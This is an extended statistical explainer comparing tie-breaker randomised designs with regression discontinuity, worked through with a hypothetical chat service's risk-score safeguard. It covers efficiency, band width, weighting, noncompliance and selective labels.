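Fitting curves instead of straight lines makes the discontinuity design's estimate at the cutoff 50% noisier but hardly affects the tie-breaker design, which is then about as precise as a full trial. A smaller band also helps. With a tenth of the cases randomised, the relative efficiency at the cutoff is 1.35, compared with 1.06 for straight lines, and with a third it is 3.66 out of a possible 4. Under a fixed cutoff, each arm's data stop exactly where the operator wants an estimate, and a small change in the bend of a curve moves its end a long way. The lottery supplies cases from both arms on both sides of that point.

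At the highest score, a fixed cutoff gives a standard error of 12.6 percentage points, which is useless for an outcome whose average rate is 10%. The full trial is 49 times as efficient there. The tie-breaker design is much better than a fixed cutoff but still too noisy to detect any plausible effect of a warning.

MDRC's guide recommends the simplest possible model, because precision falls as the model becomes more complicated. For evenly spread scores, it reports that a discontinuity design needs 4 times the sample of a randomised trial when the model uses straight lines, 7.1 times with a cubic curve common to both arms, and 9 times with a separate quadratic curve for each arm. Owen and Varian's formulas give a factor of 4 for the separate quadratic curves, because they assume that the trial's analyst fits the same curves and estimates the effect at the cutoff. This raises the trial's variance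 by a factor of 2.25, which reduces the 9 to 4. MDRC instead uses a trial whose estimate doesn't become noisier when curves are added to the model. An operator who only wanted the average effect from a trial wouldn't need curves, so 9 is the fairer comparison for that purpose.

A straight-line model gives a more precise estimate than a curved one, but the estimate may be biased if harm doesn't rise in a straight line with the risk score. With a fixed cutoff, the operator has to choose between that risk of bias and a curved model whose estimate may be too noisy to use. Owen and Varian treat the quadratic result as a warning because quadratic curves are only slightly more complicated than straight lines.

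### Without assuming a shape

Kluger and Owen compare the two designs using the method that most analysts now apply to a fixed cutoff. The analyst fits straight lines to only the cases within a distance h of the cutoff, rather than choosing one shape for the whole range of scores. Most versions give less weight to cases near the edge of this window.

A wider window (a larger h) includes more cases, but a straight line approximates the curve less well across it. The squared error from curvature grows in proportion to h⁴, while the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/(Nh). The best window width therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/5) as data accumulate. With enough data, the window fits entirely inside the randomised band, so a lottery assigned every case in the analysis. The result that a fixed cutoff needs about 2.8 times as many subjects applies to that situation.

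This calculation still includes the factor of 4 from the two-line model. When points are evenly spaced along a line, the estimate of the line's height has four times the variance at its end as in its middle. A fixed cutoff puts all the warned cases on one side and all the unwarned cases on the other, so the analyst has to estimate each line's height at its end. With a lottery, both arms have cases on both sides of the cutoff, and the analyst can estimate the heights at the middle. Regression discontinuity therefore has four times the variance of a lottery over the same window.

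The analyst can, however, use a different window for each design. With equal weights, Kluger and Owen's formulas imply that curvature causes half as much bias at the end of a fitted line as in its middle, so the best window for regression discontinuity is about 1.7 times as wide as the tie-breaker's. The extra cases recover some of the lost precision. When each design uses its best window, the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value) is 2.3 times as large for regression discontinuity as for the tie-breaker.

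A design with a sharp cutoff needs about 2.8 times as many subjects to match the tie-breaker design's precision. Its mean squared error is 2.3 times as large at the same sample size, and the error falls in proportion to the number of subjects to the power −4/5, so the multiple is 2.3 to the power 5/4. Kluger and Owen tried seven common ways of weighting the cases, and in all of them the tie-breaker design needed between 35% and 36% as many subjects as the sharp cutoff.

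If a safeguard experiment needs fewer subjects, the classifier has to stay frozen for less time. If traffic is steady and a tie-breaker experiment needs three weeks, a fixed cutoff would need about eight and a half weeks to estimate the effect at 0.80 with the same precision. The operator may well have retrained the classifier by then.

### Which figure applies

The figure of 2.8 and the finding that a narrow band adds only 6% apply to different amounts of data. The 2.8 doesn't depend on the width of the band because, with enough cases, the best window fits inside even a very narrow band. Kluger and Owen expect that in many real studies it won't fit, because the window narrows so slowly that halving its width takes 32 times as many cases.

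They therefore also calculate what happens when the window is fixed and wider than the band. If δ is the band's half-width divided by the window's, and if cases are evenly spread and equally weighted, the relative efficiency at the cutoff is:

1 + 6δ² − 3δ⁴

This is Owen and Varian's formula again, with δ in place of Δ. The efficiency depends on the share of analysed cases that went through the lottery, not the share of all traffic. Suppose the chat operator's band runs from 0.70 to 0.90. If the analysis includes scores from 0.60 to 1.00, δ is 1/2 and the efficiency is 2.31. If it includes only scores from 0.70 to 0.90, δ is 1 and the efficiency is 4, or 3.6 if the weights fall steadily to zero at the edges.

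That comparison uses the same window for both designs, although the analyst of a fixed cutoff would prefer a wider one. For the effect at the cutoff, 2.8 applies when there is enough data for the best window to fit inside the band, and the formula applies when the analysis includes cases from outside it. Including those cases mixes random assignments with fixed ones, so the estimate then depends on the lines being nearly straight across the whole window.

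Neither figure applies to the average effect over the band, which a fixed cutoff can't estimate without further assumptions. The average is also easier to estimate than the effect at one score. Halving its error takes four times as many cases, compared with about 5.7 times as many for the effect at a single score.

Studies of education suggest that a fixed cutoff can lose even more precision. Schochet (2008), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, examined designs that assign whole groups of pupils, such as schools, and found that a discontinuity design typically needed three to four times the sample of a randomised experiment. The usual multiple therefore seems to hold when groups are assigned, which is reassuring for an operator who randomises accounts with several conversations each. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs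 in Education*, a working paper that uses data from four published studies, puts the multiple between 9 and 17.

The working paper attributes the larger figure mainly to the choice of window. A full trial uses every subject, while an analysis near the cutoff discards most of them. If the window holds a third of the subjects, a factor of 4 becomes 12. An operator shouldn't expect a tie-breaker experiment to gain that much, because its lottery also covers only cases near the cutoff.

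An operator can calculate the gain for a particular service before running the experiment, because relative efficiency depends on the scores and the assignments but not on the outcomes. Kluger and Owen did this with enrolment figures from 711 Israeli schools, where a rule requires a year group of more than 40 pupils to be split into two classes. They simulated 1,000 lotteries for each of several band widths. The efficiencies were close to those from the formulas, even though the enrolments weren't evenly spread. An operator could run the same simulation on the scores from a shadow deployment, with the real cutoff and several possible bands.

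## How wide should the band be, and how likely should treatment be inside it?

Widening the band makes the estimate more precise, but it also removes the safeguard from more cases that the old rule would have covered. Owen and Varian use the two-line model to calculate this loss and weigh it against the information gained.

### What the lottery costs

Their formula is for an outcome where higher values are better. For the chat service, let Y now be 1 if no harmful request follows within a day, so a positive effect means the warning prevents harm. Suppose the warning prevents 4 harmful requests per 100 conversations at the cutoff, 2 per 100 at the lowest score in the analysis and 6 per 100 at the highest. The effect at rank x is 2(β₂ + β₃x), so β₂ is 0.02 and β₃ is 0.01.

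Inside the band, the lottery removes the warning from half of the conversations above the cutoff and adds it to half of those below. Take one conversation at rank x that loses its warning and one at rank −x that gains one. The first loses a benefit of 2(β₂ + β₃x) and the second gains 2(β₂ − β₃x). β₂ cancels, and the pair together loses 4β₃x. There are NΔ/4 such pairs, at an average distance of Δ/2 from the cutoff, so:

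expected cost = (NΔ/4) × 4β₃ × (Δ/2) = Nβ₃Δ²/2

The number of extra harmful requests the lottery leads to depends on how fast the benefit of a warning rises with the score, not on the average benefit. With 10,000 conversations, the fixed cutoff warns 5,000 people and prevents an average of 5 harmful requests per 100 people warned, or 250 in total. If 40% of the conversations are in the band, the lottery leads to 8 more harmful requests than the fixed cutoff. Randomising all 10,000 would lead to 50 more.

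Randomising a warning that works equally well at every score adds no harm overall, however effective the warning is, although some people lose protection and others gain it. If β₃ is negative, randomising reduces harm. This could happen if a warning deters casual users but not determined ones. Owen and Varian suggest reversing the ranking in such cases and treating the lowest scores first, which makes sense for free tutoring that strong students don't need. It would be more sensible for an operator to keep the warning for casual users and find a stronger intervention for determined ones.

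The formula also counts every harmful request equally. If requests at 0.89 are more dangerous than those at 0.71, the operator should weight them by severity, which makes β₃ larger and increases the harm from the lottery.

### Choosing the width

In return for this cost, the operator learns where the cutoff should be. Suppose a warning is worth the interruption only if it prevents at least τ harmful requests per conversation. The two-line model then gives a break-even rank:

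x* = (τ − 2β₂) / (2β₃)

If τ is 0.03, the break-even rank in the example is −0.5, and the operator should lower the cutoff to the score halfway down the lower half of the ranks. The calculation needs β₃, which Owen and Varian consider the most important of the four coefficients. They measure information as the precision of its estimate per case, which is 1/3 − (1 − Δ²)²/4, and multiply it by λ, the value of that precision for future decisions. Subtracting the cost per case, β₃Δ²/2, and setting the derivative with respect to Δ² to zero gives the best band:

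Δ = √(1 − β₃/λ)

If β₃ is at least λ, the best design has no lottery. A full trial is best only if β₃ is zero or information is infinitely valuable.

Under the formula, the best band is rarely narrow. The best Δ is between 0 and 0.1 only when β₃/λ is between 0.99 and 1, and it reaches 0.5 when the ratio falls to 0.75. For narrow bands, the loss from randomising and the information gained both grow in proportion to Δ², so if it is worth randomising a few cases, it is usually worth randomising many more.

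An operator will struggle to use the formula directly, because λ is hard to choose and β₃ is one of the things the experiment is meant to measure. Owen and Varian therefore suggest choosing the smallest band that provides a set share, ρ, of a full trial's information. In the two-line model that band is:

Δ = √(1 − √(4(1 − ρ)/3))

The table applies this to the 10,000 conversations.

| Share of a full trial's information, ρ | Share of cases randomised, Δ | Cost as a share of a full trial's | Extra harmful requests |
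|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 18% | 9 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 42% | 21 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 63% | 32 |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 50 |

A band that gives half of the information causes less than a fifth of the harm, so it seems a reasonable place to start. However, the table assumes that the warning's benefit rises linearly with the risk score. If the benefit rises steeply near the top of the scale, the harm grows faster than Δ², and the table understates it most for the widest bands.

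### When the safeguard rarely acts

The 10,000 conversations in the example are only those nearest the cutoff, even if the service handles 10 million. Owen and Varian's example of an off-centre band suggests that leaving out the rest makes little difference to the choice of design. Only 15% of cases can receive the treatment. A regression discontinuity design treats the top 15%, while a tie-breaker design treats the top 10% and a random half of the next 10%. With σ² set to 1 and every case included, the variance of the estimate of β₃ is 223.44/N for the first design and 137.56/N for the second, so the tie-breaker is 1.62 times as efficient. If the analyst keeps only the top 30% of cases, the cutoff is in the middle again, a third of the remaining cases are randomised, and the tie-breaker is 1.63 times as efficient.

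Dropping the other 70% roughly doubles both variances. But the precision gained by keeping them depends on the lines being straight down to the lowest scores, which on a chat service would mean from requests about bomb-making to requests for pasta recipes. So an operator can reasonably plan the band as if the cases near the cutoff were the whole service.

### Randomising on one side only

An operator who suspects the cutoff is too high could keep the safeguard for everyone above it and randomise only below it. Owen and Varian consider an extreme version, which treats the top half of cases and a random half of the bottom half. They reject it because its estimate of β₃ has variance 13.09/N, slightly worse than the 12/N of a fixed cutoff, and because treatment follows the score less closely.

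But β₃ describes how the effect changes across the whole range. To decide whether to lower the cutoff, the operator needs the effect at particular scores below it, such as the break-even rank of −0.5. One-sided randomisation estimates that very well. To see why, treat the two lines as separate regressions. When a line is fitted to n cases, the variance of its height at x is:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (x − average rank)² / variance of the ranks)

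Again let σ² be 1. The untreated line is fitted to N/4 cases spread evenly from −1 to 0. Their average rank is −0.5, which is also the rank where the operator wants the estimate, so the variance of that estimate is 4/N.

The treated line rests on N/2 cases above the cutoff and N/4 below. Their average rank is 1/6 and the variance of their ranks is 11/36. The distance from −0.5 to 1/6 is 2/3, which gives:

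(4/(3N)) × (1 + (4/9)/(11/36)) = 36/(11N), or about 3.3/N

The variance of the estimated effect is the sum of the two, 80/(11N). The half-effect, β₂ + β₃x, has a quarter of that variance, 20/(11N), or about 1.8/N.

With a fixed cutoff, the untreated line is fitted to N/2 cases centred on a rank of −0.5, so its variance there is only 2/N. The treated cases are all above the cutoff, with an average rank of +0.5, so the treated line has to be extrapolated down to −0.5, where its variance is 26/N. The half-effect at −0.5 therefore has a variance of 28/(4N), or 7/N. A full trial reduces this to 1.75/N. One-sided randomisation is almost as precise as a full trial at this score, and everyone who would get the warning under the fixed cutoff still gets it.

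The operator hardly needs the two-line model here, because comparing warned and unwarned conversations below the cutoff estimates the half-effect averaged over those scores with a variance of about 2/N. The design estimates the effect poorly above the cutoff. At a rank of +0.5, the variance is about 13.5/N, compared with 7/N for a fixed cutoff, because no conversations near that score go unwarned.

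In the chat example, this design adds 2,500 warnings and prevents about 75 harmful requests, because warnings below the cutoff prevent an average of 3 per 100. The added warnings also interrupt many people with legitimate requests. Owen and Varian mention this kind of design for inexpensive treatments, and a warning is closer to that than a block is. The opposite design, which randomises only above the cutoff, is equally good for deciding whether to raise the cutoff, but it withholds treatment from some of the riskiest cases and protects no one new.

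### How likely the safeguard should be inside the band

Treating cases inside the band with probability 0.5 gives close to the most precise estimate of the effect at the cutoff. Kluger and Owen show that the best probability is σ₊/(σ₊ + σ₋), where σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the outcome with and without treatment, so more cases should go to the arm with the more variable outcome. If harm follows 4% of treated cases and 6% of untreated ones, the formula gives 0.45. An operator who guesses the standard deviations badly could choose a probability so close to 0 or 1 that the estimate is less precise than one from a fixed cutoff, but any value from 0.18 to 0.82 avoids that when there are enough cases.

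The probability of treatment could also rise gradually through the band. Owen and Varian find that this doesn't help if half of the cases are to be treated and the scores are evenly spread. For any gradual rise that is symmetric around the cutoff, some ordinary tie-breaker design is equally precise and loses the same amount of benefit by treating some lower-risk cases in place of higher-risk ones.

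Li and Owen find better options when the share to be treated isn't one half. They hold constant the number of cases treated and how closely treatment follows the score, and require that the chance of treatment never falls as the score rises. Under these conditions, at least one of the best designs always uses only two treatment probabilities, one below a threshold and a higher one above it.

For the example with 15% treated, the best such design always treats the top 14.7% and gives everyone else a 0.34% chance. This lowers the variance of the estimate of β₃ from 137.56/N under the tie-breaker design to 54.90/N, with no extra short-term loss. The variance falls because the treated line is fitted to a few cases spread across the lower scores as well, instead of only to cases in the top fifth.

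Li and Owen also compare designs using data from Head Start, an American programme for children in low-income families. When it began in 1965, the 300 poorest counties got extra help writing grant applications. A tie-breaker design that randomised about 150 of the 2,804 counties would have given confidence intervals for β₃ about 29% wider than those of a two-level design with the same short-term benefit. The intervals from the fixed cutoff would have been 62% wider.

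On a chat service, most of the scattered warnings would go to people making harmless requests. A warning can't prevent harm where there is none, so its effect must be close to zero over most of the scale and can't follow a straight line from there to the cutoff. Li and Owen acknowledge that the two-line model often won't fit the whole range, and suggest analysing a narrower one. If the operator chooses a range with equal numbers of cases on each side of the cutoff and uses ranks, half of the cases are treated and the ordinary tie-breaker design is already optimal. A two-level design is more useful when the operator can't balance the two sides, for example because human reviewers can handle only a few cases.

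### Softening the edges of the band

With a band from 0.70 to 0.90, a user who lowers a conversation's score from 0.91 to 0.89 halves the chance of a warning. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) studies the same problem in lotteries for research grants and conference papers. Many funders accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest with equal chances, so a tiny change in a review can move a proposal into or out of the lottery. Using reviews from two machine-learning conferences, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah found that changing one review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under either of two existing lottery designs.

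Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, raises the chance of selection in a straight line from 0 at a lower threshold to 1 at an upper one. For the chat service, the treatment probability between 0.70 and 0.90 would be:

treatment probability = (score − 0.70) / 0.20

Lowering the score from 0.91 to 0.89 would then reduce the chance of a warning only from 1 to 0.95. Goldberg and colleagues designed the rule to make selection stable. They didn't study how well it works for measuring the effect of being selected, so using it in a safeguard experiment is still a proposal.

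The loss of precision follows from the two-line model. Owen and Varian's result on gradual scales means that precision and the benefit lost by randomizing both depend only on φ, the average product of rank and treatment. For an ordinary band, φ is 1/2 − Δ²/2. For a straight-line rise over the same range, it is 1/2 − Δ²/6, the same as for an ordinary band 58% as wide. To match the original band's precision, the rise would have to run from about 0.63 to 0.97, if scores are evenly spread. More conversations with very high scores would then enter the lottery, although each would have only a small chance of losing its warning.

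The analysis also becomes harder because warned conversations would have higher scores on average than unwarned ones, even inside the band. The operator could no longer compare the two groups directly and would have to use the logged treatment probabilities. For a first experiment, a flat band is probably better, despite the jumps in treatment probability at its edges, unless users can easily nudge their scores.

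### When many cases have the same score

Suppose the classifier is a language model that rates risk from 1 to 10, and the safeguard normally acts at 7 or above. Thousands of conversations may score exactly 7. The band can't be narrower than one score, but it doesn't need to be, because these conversations are tied, and a lottery among tied cases is what Campbell originally had in mind. Conversations scoring 8 or more always get the safeguard, those scoring 6 or less never do, and those scoring 7 are assigned at random.

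Ties make a fixed cutoff less attractive. The nearest untreated conversations score 6, and collecting more data won't bring them closer to 7, so the estimate always depends on how the analyst extends the trend across that gap. The lottery compares treated and untreated conversations with the same score, so it doesn't need a trend. Its result applies only to conversations scoring 7, and these may vary widely in actual risk if the model gives most conversations one of a few scores.

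Li and Owen's optimal designs allow the tied group to have its own treatment probability, between those of the scores below and above it. Limited review capacity can determine that probability. If 2,000 conversations score 7 and human reviewers can take 600 of them, the probability is 0.3. When all the cases are known in advance, the operator can draw exactly 600 at random, whereas randomizing each case separately could select more than the reviewers can take. If conversations arrive one at a time, reviewing the first 600 would not be a substitute for random selection, because people who write in the morning may differ from those who write at night.

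### A worked plan

The following plan is hypothetical. The operator expects harm to follow 6% of untreated conversations in the band and 4% of treated ones. It wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If p₀ and p₁ are the two rates, the standard formula for comparing two equal groups is:

conversations per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

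This gives 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,860 conversations per arm and 3,720 in total. If 0.05% of conversations fall in the band, the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged in its shadow deployment, the operator needs about 7.4 million conversations.

These figures assume that each conversation is independent. If the operator randomises accounts with four conversations each and a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, it needs 2.5 times as many conversations, or about 18.6 million. It also needs more if the effect is smaller. Detecting a reduction in harm from 6% to only 5% takes about 8,150 independent conversations per arm, or 33 million in all.

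Suppose half of the band's conversations, 1,860, score above the old cutoff. The lottery removes the safeguard from about 930 of them and gives it to about 930 below the cutoff. If the safeguard reduces harm by 2 percentage points at every score, the lottery adds about 19 expected cases of harm and prevents about 19, for no expected net change. If the safeguard reduces harm by 3 points above the cutoff and 1 point below, the lottery adds about 28 expected cases and prevents about 9, a net increase of about 19.

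The operator can reduce this harm by giving the safeguard to 80% of the band instead of half. The smaller untreated group makes the comparison less precise, so the experiment needs about 6,500 conversations in the band and 13 million overall. But only about 650 conversations lose protection, and about 2,600 gain it. Even with the uneven effect of 3 points above the old cutoff and 1 point below it, expected harm falls slightly, by about 6 cases. However, the safeguard also interrupts many more conversations below the old cutoff.

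If the whole band is moved below the cutoff, nobody loses protection. But if the effect there is only 1 point, the operator needs the 33 million conversations to detect it, assuming the band still holds 0.05% of traffic. The experiment would add the safeguard to about 8,150 conversations that would not normally get it and prevent harm in about 80 of them.

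## What can be estimated from the randomised records?

At the end of an experiment, the operator has a log with each conversation's score, treatment probability, assignment, delivered action and graded outcome. In the earlier hypothetical example, the band held 4,000 conversations, and another harmful request followed 8% of the warned ones and 12% of the others. The operator can make the same comparison within narrower ranges of scores:

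| Risk score | Conversations per arm | Rate without warning | Rate with warning | Difference (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 800 | 9.0% | 7.0% | −2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 550 | 12.0% | 8.0% | −4.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 400 | 14.0% | 9.0% | −5.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 250 | 18.4% | 9.6% | −8.8 | 3.1 |

Each row is a small randomised trial. Averaging the four differences, weighted by number of conversations, gives −4 points again. If chance had put more high-scoring conversations in one arm, comparing within rows would have corrected for most of the imbalance. The warning also seems to help more at higher scores, but the evidence is weak, since the top and bottom rows differ by 6.8 points with a standard error of 3.4. The operator should choose the score ranges before seeing any outcomes, because otherwise it is easy to move the boundaries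 until one row shows a large effect.

### Weighting by the treatment probability

Comparing the two arms directly works because every conversation in the band had the same chance of a warning. Suppose the operator had instead warned 80% of conversations above the old cutoff and 20% of those below it, with 1,000 conversations on each side:

| Risk score | Treatment probability | Warned | Harmful requests after a warning | Unwarned | Harmful requests without one |
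|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.2 | 200 | 8 | 800 | 48 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.8 | 800 | 80 | 200 | 32 |

Comparing all the warned conversations with all the unwarned ones repeats the mistake from the original logs on a smaller scale, because most warned conversations had high scores and most unwarned ones had low scores. Harmful requests followed 88 of the 1,000 warned conversations and 80 of the 1,000 unwarned ones, so this comparison makes the warning appear slightly harmful.

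Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each case in proportion to one divided by its chance of being observed under that treatment. A warned conversation from the lower range had a 0.2 chance of a warning, so it counts five times, for itself and four similar ones that went unwarned. The weighted totals are:

with a warning: 8/0.2 + 80/0.8 = 140 out of 2,000, or 7%

without a warning: 48/0.8 + 32/0.2 = 220 out of 2,000, or 11%

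The estimated effect is −4 points. Comparing cases within each row gives −2 and −6, which also average −4. Weighting is more useful when the probability changes continuously with the score, as in the Clipped Linear Lottery, because hardly any two cases then share the same probability.

The method doesn't work when the probability of a warning is 0 or 1. Every conversation scoring above 0.90 gets a warning, so weighting the unwarned conversations in the log can't make them represent those above 0.90.

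### What the lottery supports and what a model adds

An analyst can still use conversations outside the band, but the resulting estimates depend on a regression model, as Owen and Varian acknowledge about their two-line analysis.

| Estimate | Records used | Assumption beyond the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect from 0.70 to 0.90, or in any range inside it | Those in the range | None |
| Effect at exactly 0.80 | Those in the band near 0.80 | Outcomes change smoothly with the score |
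| Effect at 0.80, with less noise | Those in the band and outside it | The lines or curves fit across the whole range |
| Effect at 0.95 | Warned cases near 0.95, unwarned cases below 0.90 | The unwarned trend continues beyond the last unwarned case |

Kluger and Owen note that analysts often drop cases whose treatment wasn't random, and cite a rule of thumb that excludes cases with a treatment probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. In an ordinary tie-breaker design, this rule keeps exactly the cases in the randomised band.

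The last row of the table shows how much the estimate can depend on the model. A straight line through the four unwarned rates in the first table reaches about 22% at a score of 0.95. If 12% of warned conversations at that score lead to another harmful request, the warning seems to prevent this in 10 of every 100 conversations. But if harm climbs faster near the top of the scale and the true unwarned rate is 30%, the warning prevents it in 18. The operator can't tell from the log which rate is right, but can at least check the model inside the band by comparing its estimate of the average effect there with the estimate from the lottery.

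The comparison inside the band requires fewer assumptions than a regression discontinuity analysis. One version of that analysis treats cases near a fixed cutoff as if a lottery had decided which ones were treated. The review *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) explains that the analyst must first choose a window in which this is believable, then assume a particular lottery, for instance one that gave every case in the window the same chance of treatment. Kluger and Owen add that the method assumes outcomes inside the window don't depend on the score. A tie-breaker experiment actually randomises treatment inside the band, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a lottery, and outcomes there can vary with the score.

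Models have a safer use inside the band, where they can reduce noise without being correct. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, a paper written partly at Meta on changing cutoffs safely, combine weighting with predictions. A model first predicts, from what the operator knew before the lottery, how likely another harmful request would be with a warning. Each conversation then contributes:

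if warned: prediction + (outcome − prediction) / treatment probability

if not warned: prediction

Suppose the prediction is 0.10, the treatment probability is 0.5, and another harmful request follows the warning. The contribution is 0.10 + 0.90/0.5 = 1.90, which is impossible as a rate for one person. But averaged over many people, the weighted corrections cancel the prediction errors, even if the model is poor. The analyst repeats the calculation for the unwarned outcome and subtracts the result. Good predictions keep the corrections small and make the estimate more precise. To avoid predicting outcomes that were used to fit the model, Cho and colleagues fit it on one part of the data and use it on another.

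### When the safeguard doesn't arrive as assigned

So far, the warned arm has meant every conversation assigned a warning. Suppose a second filter shows its own warning in 10% of the band's conversations, regardless of the lottery result. Another 10% take place in old versions of the app that can't display a warning. Suppose also that another harmful request follows 8.8% of the conversations assigned a warning and 12% of those not assigned one.

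The effect of assignment is −3.2 points. This is the relevant estimate for deciding whether to keep running the safeguard as it is, with its faulty apps and overlapping filters. It understates the effect of a displayed warning, because assignment changed nothing for a fifth of the conversations.

Morrison, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Design of a Binary Instrument in a Partially Linear Model*, use the standard names for the groups involved. *Always-takers* get the treatment whatever their assignment, here because of the second filter. *Never-takers*, here the people with old apps, don't get it either way. *Compliers* get it only if assigned to it. The effect on compliers is:

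effect on compliers = effect of assignment / (share treated when assigned − share treated when not assigned)

In the example, 90% of those assigned a warning see one, as do 10% of the others, so the effect on compliers is −3.2/0.8, or −4 points. The operator can't identify every complier, since someone who was assigned a warning and saw it could be a complier or an always-taker, but knowing the share of compliers is enough for this calculation.

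The ratio is valid only if assignment affects the outcome through the treatment alone, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. When the fallback is overloaded, some people get a refusal instead, which may change what they do next and so violate this condition. The operator can then count a fallback and a refusal as one treatment, or report only the effect of assignment.

Users who ignore a warning raise the same problem. If the treatment is displaying the warning, these users were treated, and the fact that they ignored it is part of the effect. An operator might prefer to estimate the effect of reading the warning, but a user who skips the text may still notice the box and realise that a classifier has flagged the conversation. Display could then change that user's behaviour without the text being read, which would again violate the exclusion restriction, so display is the better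 definition of the treatment.

The ratio also requires that nobody does the opposite of their assignment. Morrison and colleagues give the example of a user who would have adopted a new feature but refuses it because a notification annoyed them. This is unlikely when software controls whether a warning appears.

Poor delivery increases the number of cases an experiment needs. If only 80% of cases are compliers, the effect of assignment shrinks to 80% of its full size, and the operator needs about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many cases to detect it. The earlier plan for 3,720 conversations would then need about 5,800. With 50% compliers, it would need four times the original number.

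### Designing nudges in an emergency department

An experimenter who expects overrides can plan for them. Morrison and colleagues consider emergency patients awaiting hospital admission. The experimenter proposes intensive care or a lower level of care, but the doctor can overrule the proposal, so it acts as a nudge. A machine-learning score predicts each patient's chance of going to intensive care within three hours.

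Without other constraints, their method aims for treatment that reaches half of the patients at every score:

chance of a nudge = (1 − 2 × share of always-takers) / (2 × share of compliers)

If 20% of patients at some score are always-takers and 70% are compliers, the formula gives a 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, chance of a nudge. It gives few nudges where doctors will send most patients to intensive care anyway, and many where doctors will refuse most proposals. The lowest-risk patients therefore get the most nudges towards intensive care, which Morrison and colleagues call clearly inappropriate, so they add constraints such as a limit on beds and a rule that the chance of a nudge can never fall as risk rises.

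Morrison and colleagues tested the method on records of 7,281 hospital admissions from 2015 to 2019, with time spent in the emergency department as the outcome. When 40% of patients were treated on average and sicker patients were at least as likely to get a nudge as healthier ones, their design gave a more precise estimate than a fixed cutoff at every sample size from 1,000 to 6,000. However, the hospital had never run such an experiment, so they invented the rates at which doctors would comply and simulated outcomes from the kind of model that their method assumes. The result therefore shows only that the method can work under favourable conditions.

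The pilot study may be the most useful part for safeguards. It estimates the shares of compliers and always-takers before the main experiment, using only records of which cases were assigned the intervention and which received it. An operator could run one in a few days, without waiting for graders.

### Checking the records

The operator should check the number of cases in each arm before trusting any estimate. For example, 4,000 accounts might enter the band at even odds, while the log holds 2,000 unwarned accounts and 1,800 warned ones. Chance would produce a split this uneven in about one in 850 experiments. A more likely cause is software that sometimes crashes after displaying the warning and loses the record. The missing accounts may be unusual, such as those with very long conversations, so the operator should find the fault before comparing outcomes.

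Tampering can leave the arms equal in size, as the teachers' swaps did in the Lanarkshire milk experiment. Comparing how the two arms behaved before the draw can reveal it, because a warning can't affect what people did earlier. Suppose each arm has 2,000 accounts, and 30% of the warned accounts and 36% of the others had triggered a safeguard in the month before the draw. That gap is about four standard errors, and might mean that staff have been moving accounts after the draw. An operator who compares twenty such characteristics should expect about one to differ at the 5% level by chance.

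A histogram of the scores can show whether people are avoiding the band. If 500 conversations score just below 0.70 and 400 just above, the drop is larger than chance or a gently falling curve would explain. Users may have learned to reword their requests, or a developer may be filtering them first. Either would spoil a regression discontinuity analysis at that point, because the people on either side would no longer be comparable. The lottery inside the band stays valid because it takes place after any rewording or filtering, but its result then applies to a different mix of people.

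Missing outcomes can bias the comparison even when the random assignment was perfect. Suppose graders assess all 2,000 unwarned conversations and find that 240 (12%) were followed by another harmful request. In the warned arm, they find 150 among 1,900 (7.9%), and another 100 users delete their accounts before anyone can check. If all 100 went on to make another harmful request, the warned rate would be 250 out of 2,000, or 12.5%, and the apparent benefit would vanish. This assumption is extreme, but the operator should report the range it implies, especially when more outcomes are missing in one arm.

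Checking the results repeatedly creates another kind of false alarm. If the intervention has no effect, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly find one in one experiment out of twenty, but an operator who tests at twenty evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive result will do so about a quarter of the time. One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5%.

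### Outcomes that a block hides

When a safeguard blocks an action, it also removes the evidence about whether blocking was right. For example, nobody finds out whether a card charge was fraudulent if the payment company blocks it, whereas the cardholder can dispute a charge that goes through. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes it in fraud detection, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields that have it, including medical testing, hiring and social media moderation.

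The gap is most harmful when a company trains its next model. *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Senthil Nathan's talk about the payments company Stripe, explains that the charges Stripe didn't block contain too little fraud, so a model trained only on them would "forget" how to detect the fraud that was blocked. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes a model trained on charges from 2013 and a successor, built the same way a year later, that did much worse in both validation and use. The first model had blocked the fraud it could detect, which kept that fraud out of the second model's training data. Manapat says that fraudsters adapting, a common explanation for such declines, doesn't account for so large a drop.

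Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this kind of error can be as large as the model allows. In their example, every loan applicant would repay, and 90% have a feature of −1 while 10% have +1. The model's score is the feature multiplied by a setting between 0 and some maximum. If everyone's outcomes are used for training, the best setting is 0, which ignores the feature. With any positive setting, however, the lender accepts only the applicants with +1. All of them repay, so a single round of retraining on their records alone pushes the setting to its maximum, and the model predicts with the highest confidence it can that the other 90% would default. This happens even if applicants never change their behaviour.

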